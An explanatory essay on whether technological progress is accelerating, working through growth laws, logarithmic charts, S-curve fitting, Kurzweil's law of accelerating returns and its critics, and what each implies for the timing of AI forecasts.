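# Is technological progress accelerating, and what does that imply for the timing of forecasts?

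## What does it mean to say that technological progress is accelerating?

Technological progress is growth in what people can make or do with a given amount of labour, materials and money. Economists, engineers and historians have long disagreed about whether it is speeding up, and the disagreement matters most in forecasting when technologies will arrive. Two forecasters who expect the same machines may differ by decades over their arrival if one assumes that capabilities grow by about the same amount each year (linear growth) and the other assumes that they multiply by the same factor each year (exponential growth) or grow faster still. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current test case.

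A forecast can be right about direction, the kind of change that is coming, but wrong about timing, the date it arrives. For example, in 1969 Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the company's new video telephone, the Picturephone, in *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the Bell Labs house magazine. He predicted that before the turn of the century it would displace the existing means of communication and make many trips unnecessary. Commercial service opened in Pittsburgh in 1970. The parent company, AT&T, expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*; after a year Pittsburgh had 33 sets. In 2010, ten years after Molnar's deadline, Pew Research Center's *Video calling and video chat* found that 19% of American adults had ever tried a video call. By April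 2021, 81% had made one since the pandemic began, according to Pew's *The Internet and the Pandemic*.

Molnar predicted the right direction but was off by something like twenty years. The machine already worked in 1970. The delay had more to do with its price, its need for three pairs of wires where a voice call needed one, and its being of little use to anyone whose friends and colleagues did not have one. The computer scientist Chris Harrison, quoted in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020), explains that by 2020 people already knew the technology, and the pandemic gave a whole society a sudden need for it. The forecaster Paul Saffo's rule for such cases was "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance," as recorded in the Long Now Foundation's (2008) summary of a talk.

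### What a forecast has to specify

The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast broadly, as a prediction about when a new machine or technique will appear, what it will be like, how well it will work or how fast it will spread. "Video calling will take over" could refer to most of these. A testable forecast needs a quantity, a threshold for that quantity, an event that the threshold stands for, and a date. AT&T's forecast had all four, since it predicted one million subscribers by 1980 as the sign that video calling had become ordinary.

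Molnar's forecast had an event and a date but no quantity or threshold, so people can still argue about when it came true. It came true between the two Pew surveys if the test is that half of American adults have made a video call, but it has not come true if video calls must replace visits in person. In 2021, 68% of adults told Pew Research Center that contact online or by telephone had been useful but no replacement for meeting in person.

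A single date is also a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. "2040" may mean near-certainty, or it may mean an even chance by 2040, with a one-in-ten chance by 2030 and a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2090. The definition in *Technological forecasting* makes an estimate of probability optional, which seems too lenient for long-range forecasts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, that under exponential or faster growth the margins of error widen so quickly that a mean or median may be of little help in making decisions. The National Research Council judges a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions, since nobody can know its accuracy in advance. By that standard, the one-in-ten chance of an early date may deserve more attention than the median.

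### Level, increment, growth rate and doubling time

People can disagree about whether the same numbers are accelerating because the word has more than one meaning. The *level* of a quantity is its size at a given moment. The *yearly increment* is the amount added in a year. The *growth rate* is that increment as a share of the level at the start of the year. The *doubling time* is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a yearly growth rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), so a quantity growing 50% a year doubles every 1.7 years.

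The two invented series below both start at 64 and both add 32 in the first year.

| Year | Series A: level | A: increment | A: growth rate | Series B: level | B: increment | B: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | – | – | 64 | – | – |
| 1 | 96 | 32 | 50% | 96 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 144 | 48 | 50% | 136 | 40 | 42% |
| 3 | 216 | 72 | 50% | 184 | 48 | 35% |
| 4 | 324 | 108 | 50% | 240 | 56 | 30% |

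Series A and Series B both grow by more each year than the year before, so both accelerate in the everyday sense. Series A's growth rate is constant, while Series B's falls every year, lengthening its doubling time from 1.7 years to 2.6. Series B is therefore accelerating if measured by its yearly increments, but slowing if measured by its growth rate. Neither series is accelerating in the stronger sense, which requires the growth rate to rise and doubling times to shrink.

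Computing power per dollar, a famous case of rapid technical progress, is a real example of Series A. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, which multiplies it about 37 billion times. Each year adds more than any year before it, but the growth rate has stayed roughly constant, so progress has accelerated only in the size of its yearly increments.

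Both believers in acceleration and skeptics can confuse increments with growth rates. Measured by increments, ordinary exponential growth does accelerate exponentially. The increments of Series A are 32, 48, 72 and 108, which grow by 50% a year, just as the series itself does. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, a 2013 essay from a Washington technology think tank, dismisses as nonsense the idea that innovation is "accelerating exponentially", but the phrase is a bold claim only when it refers to the growth rate, as it does for the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

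### What a logarithmic scale does to a chart

A chart's vertical axis determines which kind of acceleration a reader sees. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) explain the difference using case counts in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 0 to 2,500 is as tall as the step from 2,500 to 5,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. The slope of the line then shows relative change. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the line bends only when the growth rate changes.

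Series A and Series B look similar on a linear axis because both curve upwards. On a logarithmic axis, Series A is straight and Series B bends down, while a series with a rising growth rate would bend up. The logarithmic chart is therefore the right one for checking whether a growth rate has changed, but it makes it hard to see how much the last year added.

Experiments support this. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed about 2,000 US residents the same count of deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. With the linear chart, 83.79% answered correctly, compared with 40.66% with the logarithmic chart. The question was about increments, which a logarithmic axis squeezes together at the top. The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts. On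 average it predicted 71,250 deaths for a date one week away, while the linear group predicted 63,429 and the actual figure was 54,256. By contrast, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that a logarithmic axis helped people extrapolate when growth really was exponential, since they only had to extend a straight line.

The curves may explain part of the difference. American deaths were no longer growing at a constant rate by then, so a reader who extended the earlier straight line would overestimate later deaths. Anyone who extends a logarithmic chart of a technology runs the same risk. According to the National Research Council, extrapolation can work well but becomes unreliable when the forces that produced the trend change, and the chart does not show those forces.

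### The answer depends on the measure

Measuring acceleration first requires choosing what to count. ITIF compared several measures and found different trends. Processing power was growing exponentially and patents much more slowly. Energy use typically grew exponentially at first and then fell below the trend, while gross domestic product was growing only modestly. None of these measures technology directly. Most economists consider productivity, or output per hour of work, the closest measure, but it depends on prices and on averages across industries that may be moving in opposite directions. Energy use is flawed because it can count inefficiency as progress, as when a driver burns more fuel than a train passenger and arrives later. Processing power has little to do with how well much of the economy works, and a patent may cover the microchip or something trivial.

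Even one of these measures, patenting, can show different growth rates depending on what is counted. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, counts about 275,900 applications filed through the international patent treaty in 2025, and its *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) puts their average growth since 2020 at 0.1% a year. But WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators* reports that patenting activity worldwide grew by 4.9% in 2024, its fifth year of growth.

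Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the period measured. The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* retells the economist Robert Gordon's example of the speed of mass travel, which rose from about 5 km/h in the horse-drawn omnibus of 1860 to about 800 km/h in the Boeing 707 of 1958. This 160-fold increase averages to a doubling about every 13 years. Speeds then stopped rising, so a forecast that extended the trend from 1958 would have been wrong about every decade since.

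Progress in AI can mean growth in inputs, such as computing power, or in outputs, meaning what AI systems can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of an input, "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply three yearly factors, better hardware (1.5), more spending on it (2.5) and more efficient algorithms (3), to get about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Capability would also grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective compute, but only linearly if each further step took exponentially more compute. They leave open both possibilities and everything between them.

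Measures of output also have problems. A benchmark score given as a percentage cannot exceed 100, so it must flatten near the top however fast the systems improve. Researchers can avoid this ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale, but such a scale usually has arbitrary units and no natural zero. Growth rates and doubling times only make sense for quantities that have a natural zero, such as dollars or hours.

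METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. One attraction of this measure is that it is in hours, which can meaningfully double. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the doubling time of seven months that METR first reported and converts it into growth of over 200% a year, so that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year". The conversion is correct, since 2 to the power 12/7 is about 3.3, but it applies to the length of the tasks. It doesn't show that a system that can manage three-hour tasks is three times as capable as one that can manage one-hour tasks.

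People who agree on the measure can still disagree about the shape of the curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the data that METR had read as exponential. They found that the steepest point had already passed. They wrote in February 2026, so the fit covers only models released by then. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rival forecast.

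### Three events that "transformative change" may mean

Forecasts of fast change often describe a technology as "transformative" without specifying what event would qualify. There are at least three candidates. The first is a machine capability, where a system can do some task, or every intellectual task, as well as a human expert. The second is the automation of research, where machines do most of the work that produces better machines. The third is a change in economic growth, measured by output per person.

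Milestones in AI's ability to do research can be some way apart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the verification of limits on AI, distinguishes an "Automated Coder", the point at which AI systems automate machine learning engineering, from AI that surpasses human scientists in all domains. The model assumes that, with the same computing power, research runs ten times as fast at the later milestone as at the earlier one. The tenfold figure is a modelling choice, not a measurement. The time between the two milestones depends on how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress after the first, so a forecaster may be confident about one date and have little idea of the other.

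AI could transform the economy before the most advanced machines arrive. Genewein and colleagues describe a "Cognitive Industrialization" in which the intellectual work that present AI can do becomes a cheap, standard commodity. They assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the most capable AI systems did not improve. They also allow that human-level AI could turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet, and that tasks which still require people could become bottlenecks.

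Economic transformation is also the easiest of these events to predict vaguely. Peter Diamandis, the author of *Abundance*, wrote that within a generation everyone would have access to goods and services once reserved for the wealthy few. ITIF estimated that this would require world productivity to grow at about eight times its recent rate, which gives readers a figure they can check against the record.

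A person can consistently expect automated AI research by 2030 and no break in economic growth before the 2050s, because these are different events. Two forecasters disagree about timing only when they date the same event differently, and that difference may depend largely on the growth law each assumes.

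## How far apart do growth models put the same event?

A single equation covers most of the growth laws that forecasters assume:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here *A* is the level, dA/dt is the amount added per unit of time, *k* is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly the level affects its own growth. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1).

Growth is linear when *p* = 0 and exponential when *p* = 1. Between 0 and 1, the yearly increments get larger but the growth rate falls, as in Series B. At *p* = 1/2, for example, the level eventually rises with the square of time. Above 1, the growth rate rises with the level, and growth is hyperbolic, so the level would reach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from this equation to study AI that helps build better AI, where *p* depends on how much each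 improvement speeds up the search for the next.

The logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L), produces an S-curve by adding a term with a ceiling, *L*, to exponential growth. While *A* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly increase in *A* is largest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then shrinks towards zero.

### From a growth law to a date

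At level *A*, a small gain dA takes dA/(kA^p) years. Adding up these times from level 1 to a target *M* gives the total.

| Growth law | Time from level 1 to target M |
|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | (M − 1) / k |
| Exponential (p = 1) | ln M / k |
| Hyperbolic (p above 1) | (1 − M^(1−p)) / (k(p − 1)) |
| Logistic, for M below L | ln[M(L − 1) / (L − M)] / k |

Under linear growth, the wait is almost proportional to the target. Under exponential growth, it depends on the target's logarithm, so every further tenfold gain takes the same number of years. In the hyperbolic formula, the term containing *M* shrinks towards zero as *M* grows, so no target takes longer than 1/(k(p − 1)) years, the point at which the curve diverges.

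The exponent depends on the scale as well as the technology. Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithms of a quantity that determines a player's odds of winning. As Ord points out, chess programs have therefore improved roughly linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Both scales give the same date if the forecaster also converts the target, since a thousandfold gain in odds is 1,200 Elo points. Taking the pace from one scale and the target from the other can give the wrong date.

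### A worked example

A hypothetical technology starts at level 1 and takes one year to double for the first time under every growth law. The table shows how many years it takes to reach four targets under each law.

| Growth law | 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 each year | 3 | 999 | 9,999 | 999,999 |
| Between linear and exponential (p = 1/2) | 2.4 | 74 | 239 | 2,412 |
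| Exponential: doubles every year | 2 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 19.9 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 1.9 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Hyperbolic with p = 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The fourth row uses a rule from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, turns the rule into an equation by treating the doubling times as a geometric series. If the first doubling takes one year, *n* doublings take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 years. A thousandfold gain is just under ten doublings and takes 6.5 years. The sum approaches 10 as *n* grows, so the curve diverges at year 10.

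This rule is hyperbolic growth in another form. Under the power law, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, and that factor equals 0.9 when *p* is about 1.15. So an exponent only slightly above 1 moves a millionfold gain from year 20 to year 9.

For the fourfold target, by contrast, the choice between constant doubling and the 10% rule moves the date by about five weeks. Even a linear forecast puts it only a year later than constant doubling does. The choice of growth law therefore matters little for an event two doublings away, but it accounts for most of the disagreement about the date of an event twenty doublings away.

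Ord treats a date at which a model diverges, such as year 10 in the example, as a sign that something outside the model must take over earlier. He doubts that anyone in the field expects the quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola that holds only for a short time can still cover a huge range. In the example, the level climbs from a thousand to a million between years 6.5 and 8.8.

Superexponential growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit, so the level is finite at every date. But this curve reaches a thousandfold gain in 2.9 years and a millionfold gain in 3.6, well before the 10% rule does, and by year 10 it has doubled more than 12,000 times. Knowing whether a curve has a finite end date is therefore little help in predicting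 when it will pass a particular target.

On an S-curve, the date depends on how close the target is to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 2,000 times the starting level, a thousandfold gain takes 11 years, one year more than under pure exponential growth. With a ceiling of 1,010 times it takes 16.6 years, and with a ceiling of 900 times it never happens. Almost all technologies turn out to follow an S-curve, but this delays a forecast much only if the ceiling is near or below the target.

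### How much an error in the target matters

Forecasters are often unsure what level an event requires. Suppose the event in the example needs a level of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The linear forecast moves from year 999 to year 9,999. The exponential forecast moves 3.3 years later, as it would if the required level rose from a million to ten million. Under the 10% rule, the change from 1,000 to 10,000 delays the forecast by one year, and the change from a million to ten million delays it by about four months.

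This is why a steep exponential trend can give a usable date even when the measurements behind it are poor. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a tenfold error in its estimates of AI time horizons would change arrival dates by only about two years. A tenfold error is log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings, and METR then measured seven months per doubling.

An error in the pace, by contrast, changes the wait proportionally, so if the doubling time is twice as long as the forecaster thought, the wait is too. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* projected that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2030 if METR's longer-term trend held, and in 2027 if the faster trend of the latest models did. The choice of trend changed the date more than a tenfold error in the target would have.

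Hyperbolic forecasts take this to an extreme, because the date at which they diverge doesn't depend on the starting level or the target. The time until divergence is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. titotal reports that one reader of *AI 2027* lowered the starting time horizon in its simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, and the most likely date for a superhuman AI coder was still mid-2026. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the scenario's initial figure, the same change would have added more than 13 years.

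titotal takes this as a reason for suspicion, while allowing that the curve might serve as an approximation over a short period. The suspicion seems fair. A date that hardly responds to the starting point or the goal looks robust, but it rests almost entirely on two other numbers. In the worked example, if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, a thousandfold gain takes 8.0 years and the curve diverges at year 20. At 20% the figures are 4.5 years and year 5. The original simulation fixed the shortening at 10% with no allowance for error.

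### Why early data cannot settle the shape

It is hard to choose between growth laws from the record so far, because laws that put distant events years apart are nearly identical at the start. In the worked example, the exponential curve reaches 4.0 after two years and the 10% rule reaches 4.3, so an observer who can measure the level only to within 10% cannot tell them apart. After three years the levels are 8.0 and 10.4, and the difference begins to show if the measurements are good and nothing else has disturbed the trend.

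S-curves are even harder to tell apart from exponential growth early on. After five years, pure exponential growth has reached 32, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000 has reached 31.6. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but very little about what eventually slows growth. They construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Even unlimited perfect measurements below that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

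A logistic curve bends slightly from the beginning, so perfect data would reveal its ceiling, but in practice noise hides this bend. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), fitting a logistic curve to data from its early and middle stages left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy until the curve reaches its midpoint, when growth is already at its fastest.

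The errors also tend to run in one direction, with the slowdown predicted too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that fits to an unfinished S-curve tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise. A July 2020 paper forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound when the force slowing growth builds up gradually.

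That bias is a reason to be careful with any fitted curve whose turning point lies near the latest data, including the one Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. Their curve fits more closely than METR's exponential, but they caution that the comparison isn't rigorous because their curve has more parameters. A better fit helps less than knowledge from outside the data, such as the size of the population in an epidemic or a known physical limit on a technology.

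Hyperbolic fits have a similar weakness. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* notes that if the growth rate rises with even a tiny positive power of the level, the curve diverges at a finite date. With *p* = 1.01 in the worked example, a thousandfold gain takes 9.7 years, compared with 10.0 under exponential growth, yet the curve diverges after about 145 years. The paper reports that fitting such curves directly to population and economic series gave many different solutions, with errors that differed by a few percent at most. The results were stable only when the end date was fixed before estimating the exponent, so the method is of limited use for predicting the end date.

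### How soon an observer could detect acceleration

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how much data it takes to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth under favourable conditions. In their model, progress consists of "ideas" that arrive at random moments, each multiplying the level by the same factor. If ideas arrive at a constant average rate, growth is exponential on average. If the rate rises with each idea, growth is hyperbolic. An observer records the gaps between ideas and, after a set number, decides once whether the rate is constant or rising.

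Let ℓ be the amount by which each idea raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the number of ideas needed is approximately

n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

when ℓ is small. The exponent comes from the way the evidence builds up. After *n* ideas the logarithm of the rate has drifted by about nℓ. The evidence from each gap grows with the square of that drift, so the total grows as ℓ²n³. To reach a fixed standard of evidence, *n* must rise in proportion to the cube root of 1/ℓ².

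Li and colleagues illustrate this with *p* = 1.39 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. If each idea improves the technology by 1%, then ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1.01) = 0.0039, and the formula gives about 129 ideas, close to the exact figure of 130. On average, it takes 6.6 months for all 130 to arrive, and by then the level has risen about 3.6-fold. About 10 months then remain until the curve diverges, which is 60% of the time expected at the start.

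The warning comes much later if progress happens in large steps. When each idea doubles the level, the observer needs only nine ideas, but these multiply the level by 512 and take 17.3 months on average. That leaves 1.7 months, or 9% of the wait originally expected. Small, frequent improvements give an observer many more gaps to compare before the level has risen far.

Real observers would do worse than the observer in the model, who knows the initial rate and the exact size of the acceleration to look for, sees every idea as it arrives, and knows that any acceleration began at the start of the record. Li and colleagues expect that an observer who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough. People watching a real technology see products, papers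 and test scores, and have to guess how many ideas went into them.

### How uncertain the date stays

Because new ideas arrive at random, even someone who knew the growth law and all its parameters could not predict the exact date. In the same illustration, a smooth curve with no randomness diverges after 16.7 months. If each idea raises the level by 1%, the random version also diverges after 16.7 months on average, and 90% of the time it does so between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles the level, the average is 19.0 months and the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

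Li and colleagues prove that, in this model, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks in days and weeks as the date approaches but stays the same as a fraction of the time remaining. This is because the process near its end is a sped-up copy of the process at its beginning, so the same few large, unpredictable steps always lie ahead. With doubling-sized ideas, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. Once doublings are expected to take a month, the expected time left is 4.2 months, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 months.

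For planning, the doubling time is then a better guide than the calendar date. If a response takes twelve months to prepare and must have a 95% chance of being ready in time, preparation has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the illustration, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would have less than a 95% chance of being ready in time.

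Uncertainty about the exponent accounts for more of the distant dates than randomness does. The wait until divergence is roughly 1/(k(p − 1)), so it is very long when the exponent p is only just above 1. Li and colleagues took a range of plausible exponents for AI research and kept the same initial pace. The exponent had a 74% chance of exceeding 1. In those cases the median wait was 17.3 months, but there was a 15% chance that it would be more than five years and a 7% chance that it would be more than ten. The average wait was infinite, even though each of those curves diverges at a finite date.

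## Does linear thinking explain scepticism about fast timelines?

People who expect fast technological change often attribute doubts about early dates mostly to a habit of mind. They argue that people extend the recent pace of change in a straight line, and so underestimate anything that grows exponentially. Kurzweil made this argument famous, but an earlier version is almost a century older.

### From coal to computers

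The American historian Henry Adams set out a "law of acceleration" in 1904, measuring progress by world coal output. In *A Law of Acceleration*, reprinted in Yale Union's *In Comparison*, he estimated that output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He wrote that if progress continued at this rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

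Adams also blamed "mental inertia" for the belief that the acceleration could not last. Fifty years earlier, he wrote, scientists had taken this for granted, and two generations had followed the economist John Stuart Mill in expecting a stationary period. He was right that coal output had grown faster than they expected, but his own extrapolation then failed. Doubling every decade would have multiplied coal output 1,024 times during the 20th century, and actual growth was far smaller.

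By 1909 Adams had extended the law to thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Steady doubling doesn't reach infinity by any date, so his forecast needed a stronger assumption than the coal figures could support.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form. He predicted a technological "singularity", a point at which machines more intelligent than people make earlier ways of understanding human affairs useless. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be more certain that this would happen than of how it would happen. Ten years later he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to the same window in *The Technological Singularity*.

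### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process whose rate of progress rises exponentially. Engineers use each generation of tools to make the next, such as existing computers to design new ones, so better tools lead to further improvements sooner. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which speeds progress further.

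Progress with any single method follows an S-curve, eventually slowing as the method reaches its limit. Kurzweil responds that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit, so successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. By his count, computing had already used five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow.

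He also gives a simple model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, so dW/dt = cW and growth is exponential. If spending on computing, *N*, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = cNW. The growth rate of knowledge is now cN, which itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result a "double exponential". It is superexponential but not hyperbolic, because the level stays finite at every date. (The formula he prints for this case has the square of time in the exponent, which gives slower growth than the equation does, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

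The data are the speeds per dollar of 49 calculators and computers. Kurzweil found that speed per dollar doubled every three years in 1910–1950, every two years in 1950–1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. In his fitted curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century.

He argues that most people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve is almost straight and recent experience dominates memory. He calls this habit the "intuitive linear" view. In remarks transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2013), he adds an evolutionary explanation. People who saw an animal coming towards them had to predict where it would be, and a linear prediction worked well. He thinks that even sophisticated scientists rely on the same intuition when they think about technology.

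The Human Genome Project is a good example for Kurzweil's argument. He reports that critics calculated from the scanning speeds of the time that the work would take thousands of years, yet the fifteen-year project finished slightly early. The critics made the mistake he describes, because they assumed the speed would stay constant. A job that would take 5,000 years at its starting speed takes about 12 years if the speed doubles every year.

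### How a century comes to hold 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. His premise is that the rate doubles every decade. His totals come out if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then runs at twice the starting rate and yields 20 years of progress. The second runs at four times and yields 40, and the next five years run at eight times and yield another 40. That makes 100 years of progress in 25 calendar years. Over the whole century, the sum is

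10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century contains about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 of those take 30 calendar years. This correction is small compared with the effect of the premise. About half of the 20,460 years fall in the final decade, so Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, put the next 90 years at 10,000 years of change and the next 100 at 20,000.

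The figure is hard to interpret because a "year of progress" could mean two things. If it means a fixed amount of added capability, a rate that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth of 7.2% a year, much slower than that of computing. If it means a fixed number of doublings, the growth rate itself would have to rise about a thousandfold in a century, whereas on Kurzweil's own curve for computing it rises 3.4-fold. He defines the rate as the frequency of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, which fits either meaning.

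In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave a different version of the calculation. He wrote that the achievements of the 20th century would have taken only 20 years at the pace of 2000, and that people would match them in the 14 years after 2000 and again in the 7 after that. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that this reasoning, taken literally, soon becomes absurd. If each interval after 2000 were half as long as the last, the intervals would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028.

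However, a rate that doubles every decade does not have this consequence. Successive portions of progress, each equal to 20 years at the initial rate, would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the sum of intervals that shrink in this way grows without limit. Kurzweil also says that growth remains finite, and his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, rather than to a point of infinite density.

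His dates therefore depend on thresholds. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. If his estimate for one brain were wrong by a factor of 100, the 2023 date would move by only about six years. But his dates could be off by much more if raw computing power is the wrong thing to count.

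### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made this objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it was a very long way off. In the passages Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes, they argue that faster hardware is not enough, because running existing software faster does not make it smarter. They say smarter software would require either a detailed understanding of the brain or new theories of intelligence.

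Allen and Greaves argue that both routes run into a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they typically need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. Such progress "doesn't happen on a reliable exponential growth curve". Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

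Kurzweil replied to Allen within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and cited only his 2001 essay. Even in that essay, Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and proposes to develop the software by copying the brain's design, using scanners whose resolution improves with each generation.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding it. In a passage quoted in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he says that researchers would need to learn in detail how types of neurons work and how the brain's functional modules connect, and could then use that knowledge to design intelligent systems. So Kurzweil and Allen agreed that understanding had to come first but disagreed about how fast it would come. Better scanners produce more data, but the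 complexity brake is a claim about how hard the data are to understand.

*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on Skepticblog, had already made this point by comparing the genome with the brain. The last 10% of the genome was as hard to decode as the first 10%, so faster machines directly sped up progress. But brain research keeps uncovering new levels of complexity, which offsets the exponential improvement in tools.

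Rising difficulty can completely offset improvements in research tools. If the tools double in power every two years, but each step towards understanding the brain takes twice as much work as the last, the steps come at a constant pace of one every two years. Someone who assumes both will forecast linear progress in understanding while accepting that the tools improve exponentially.

Allen and Greaves did not show that the offset is this large. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks their argument into numbered premises and finds that the contested ones are about speed, namely that brain science and AI research would both be too slow to produce human-level AI by 2045. Without comparable measures of progress in either field, the fact that progress is slow and much remains to be done does not rule out human-level AI by a particular year. Later evidence also counts against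 the claim about what AI requires, since large AI systems have learned much of what they can do from data, without a detailed theory of the human brain.

### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil has a measured trend for computing, but he relies on milestones for the longer history of life and technology. According to his 2001 essay, the first cells took billions of years, the major shifts of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and a paradigm shift in technology took a century or two around the year 1000 but only a few years by 2001.

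People who draw up such a list know recent history in more detail, so they choose more milestones from it. Suppose someone names the most important event of the past ten years, then one from the past hundred, the past thousand and so on. The gaps between events will tend to shrink about tenfold at each step towards the present, whatever the true pace of change. Someone who followed the same procedure in 1900 would have found progress accelerating towards 1900.

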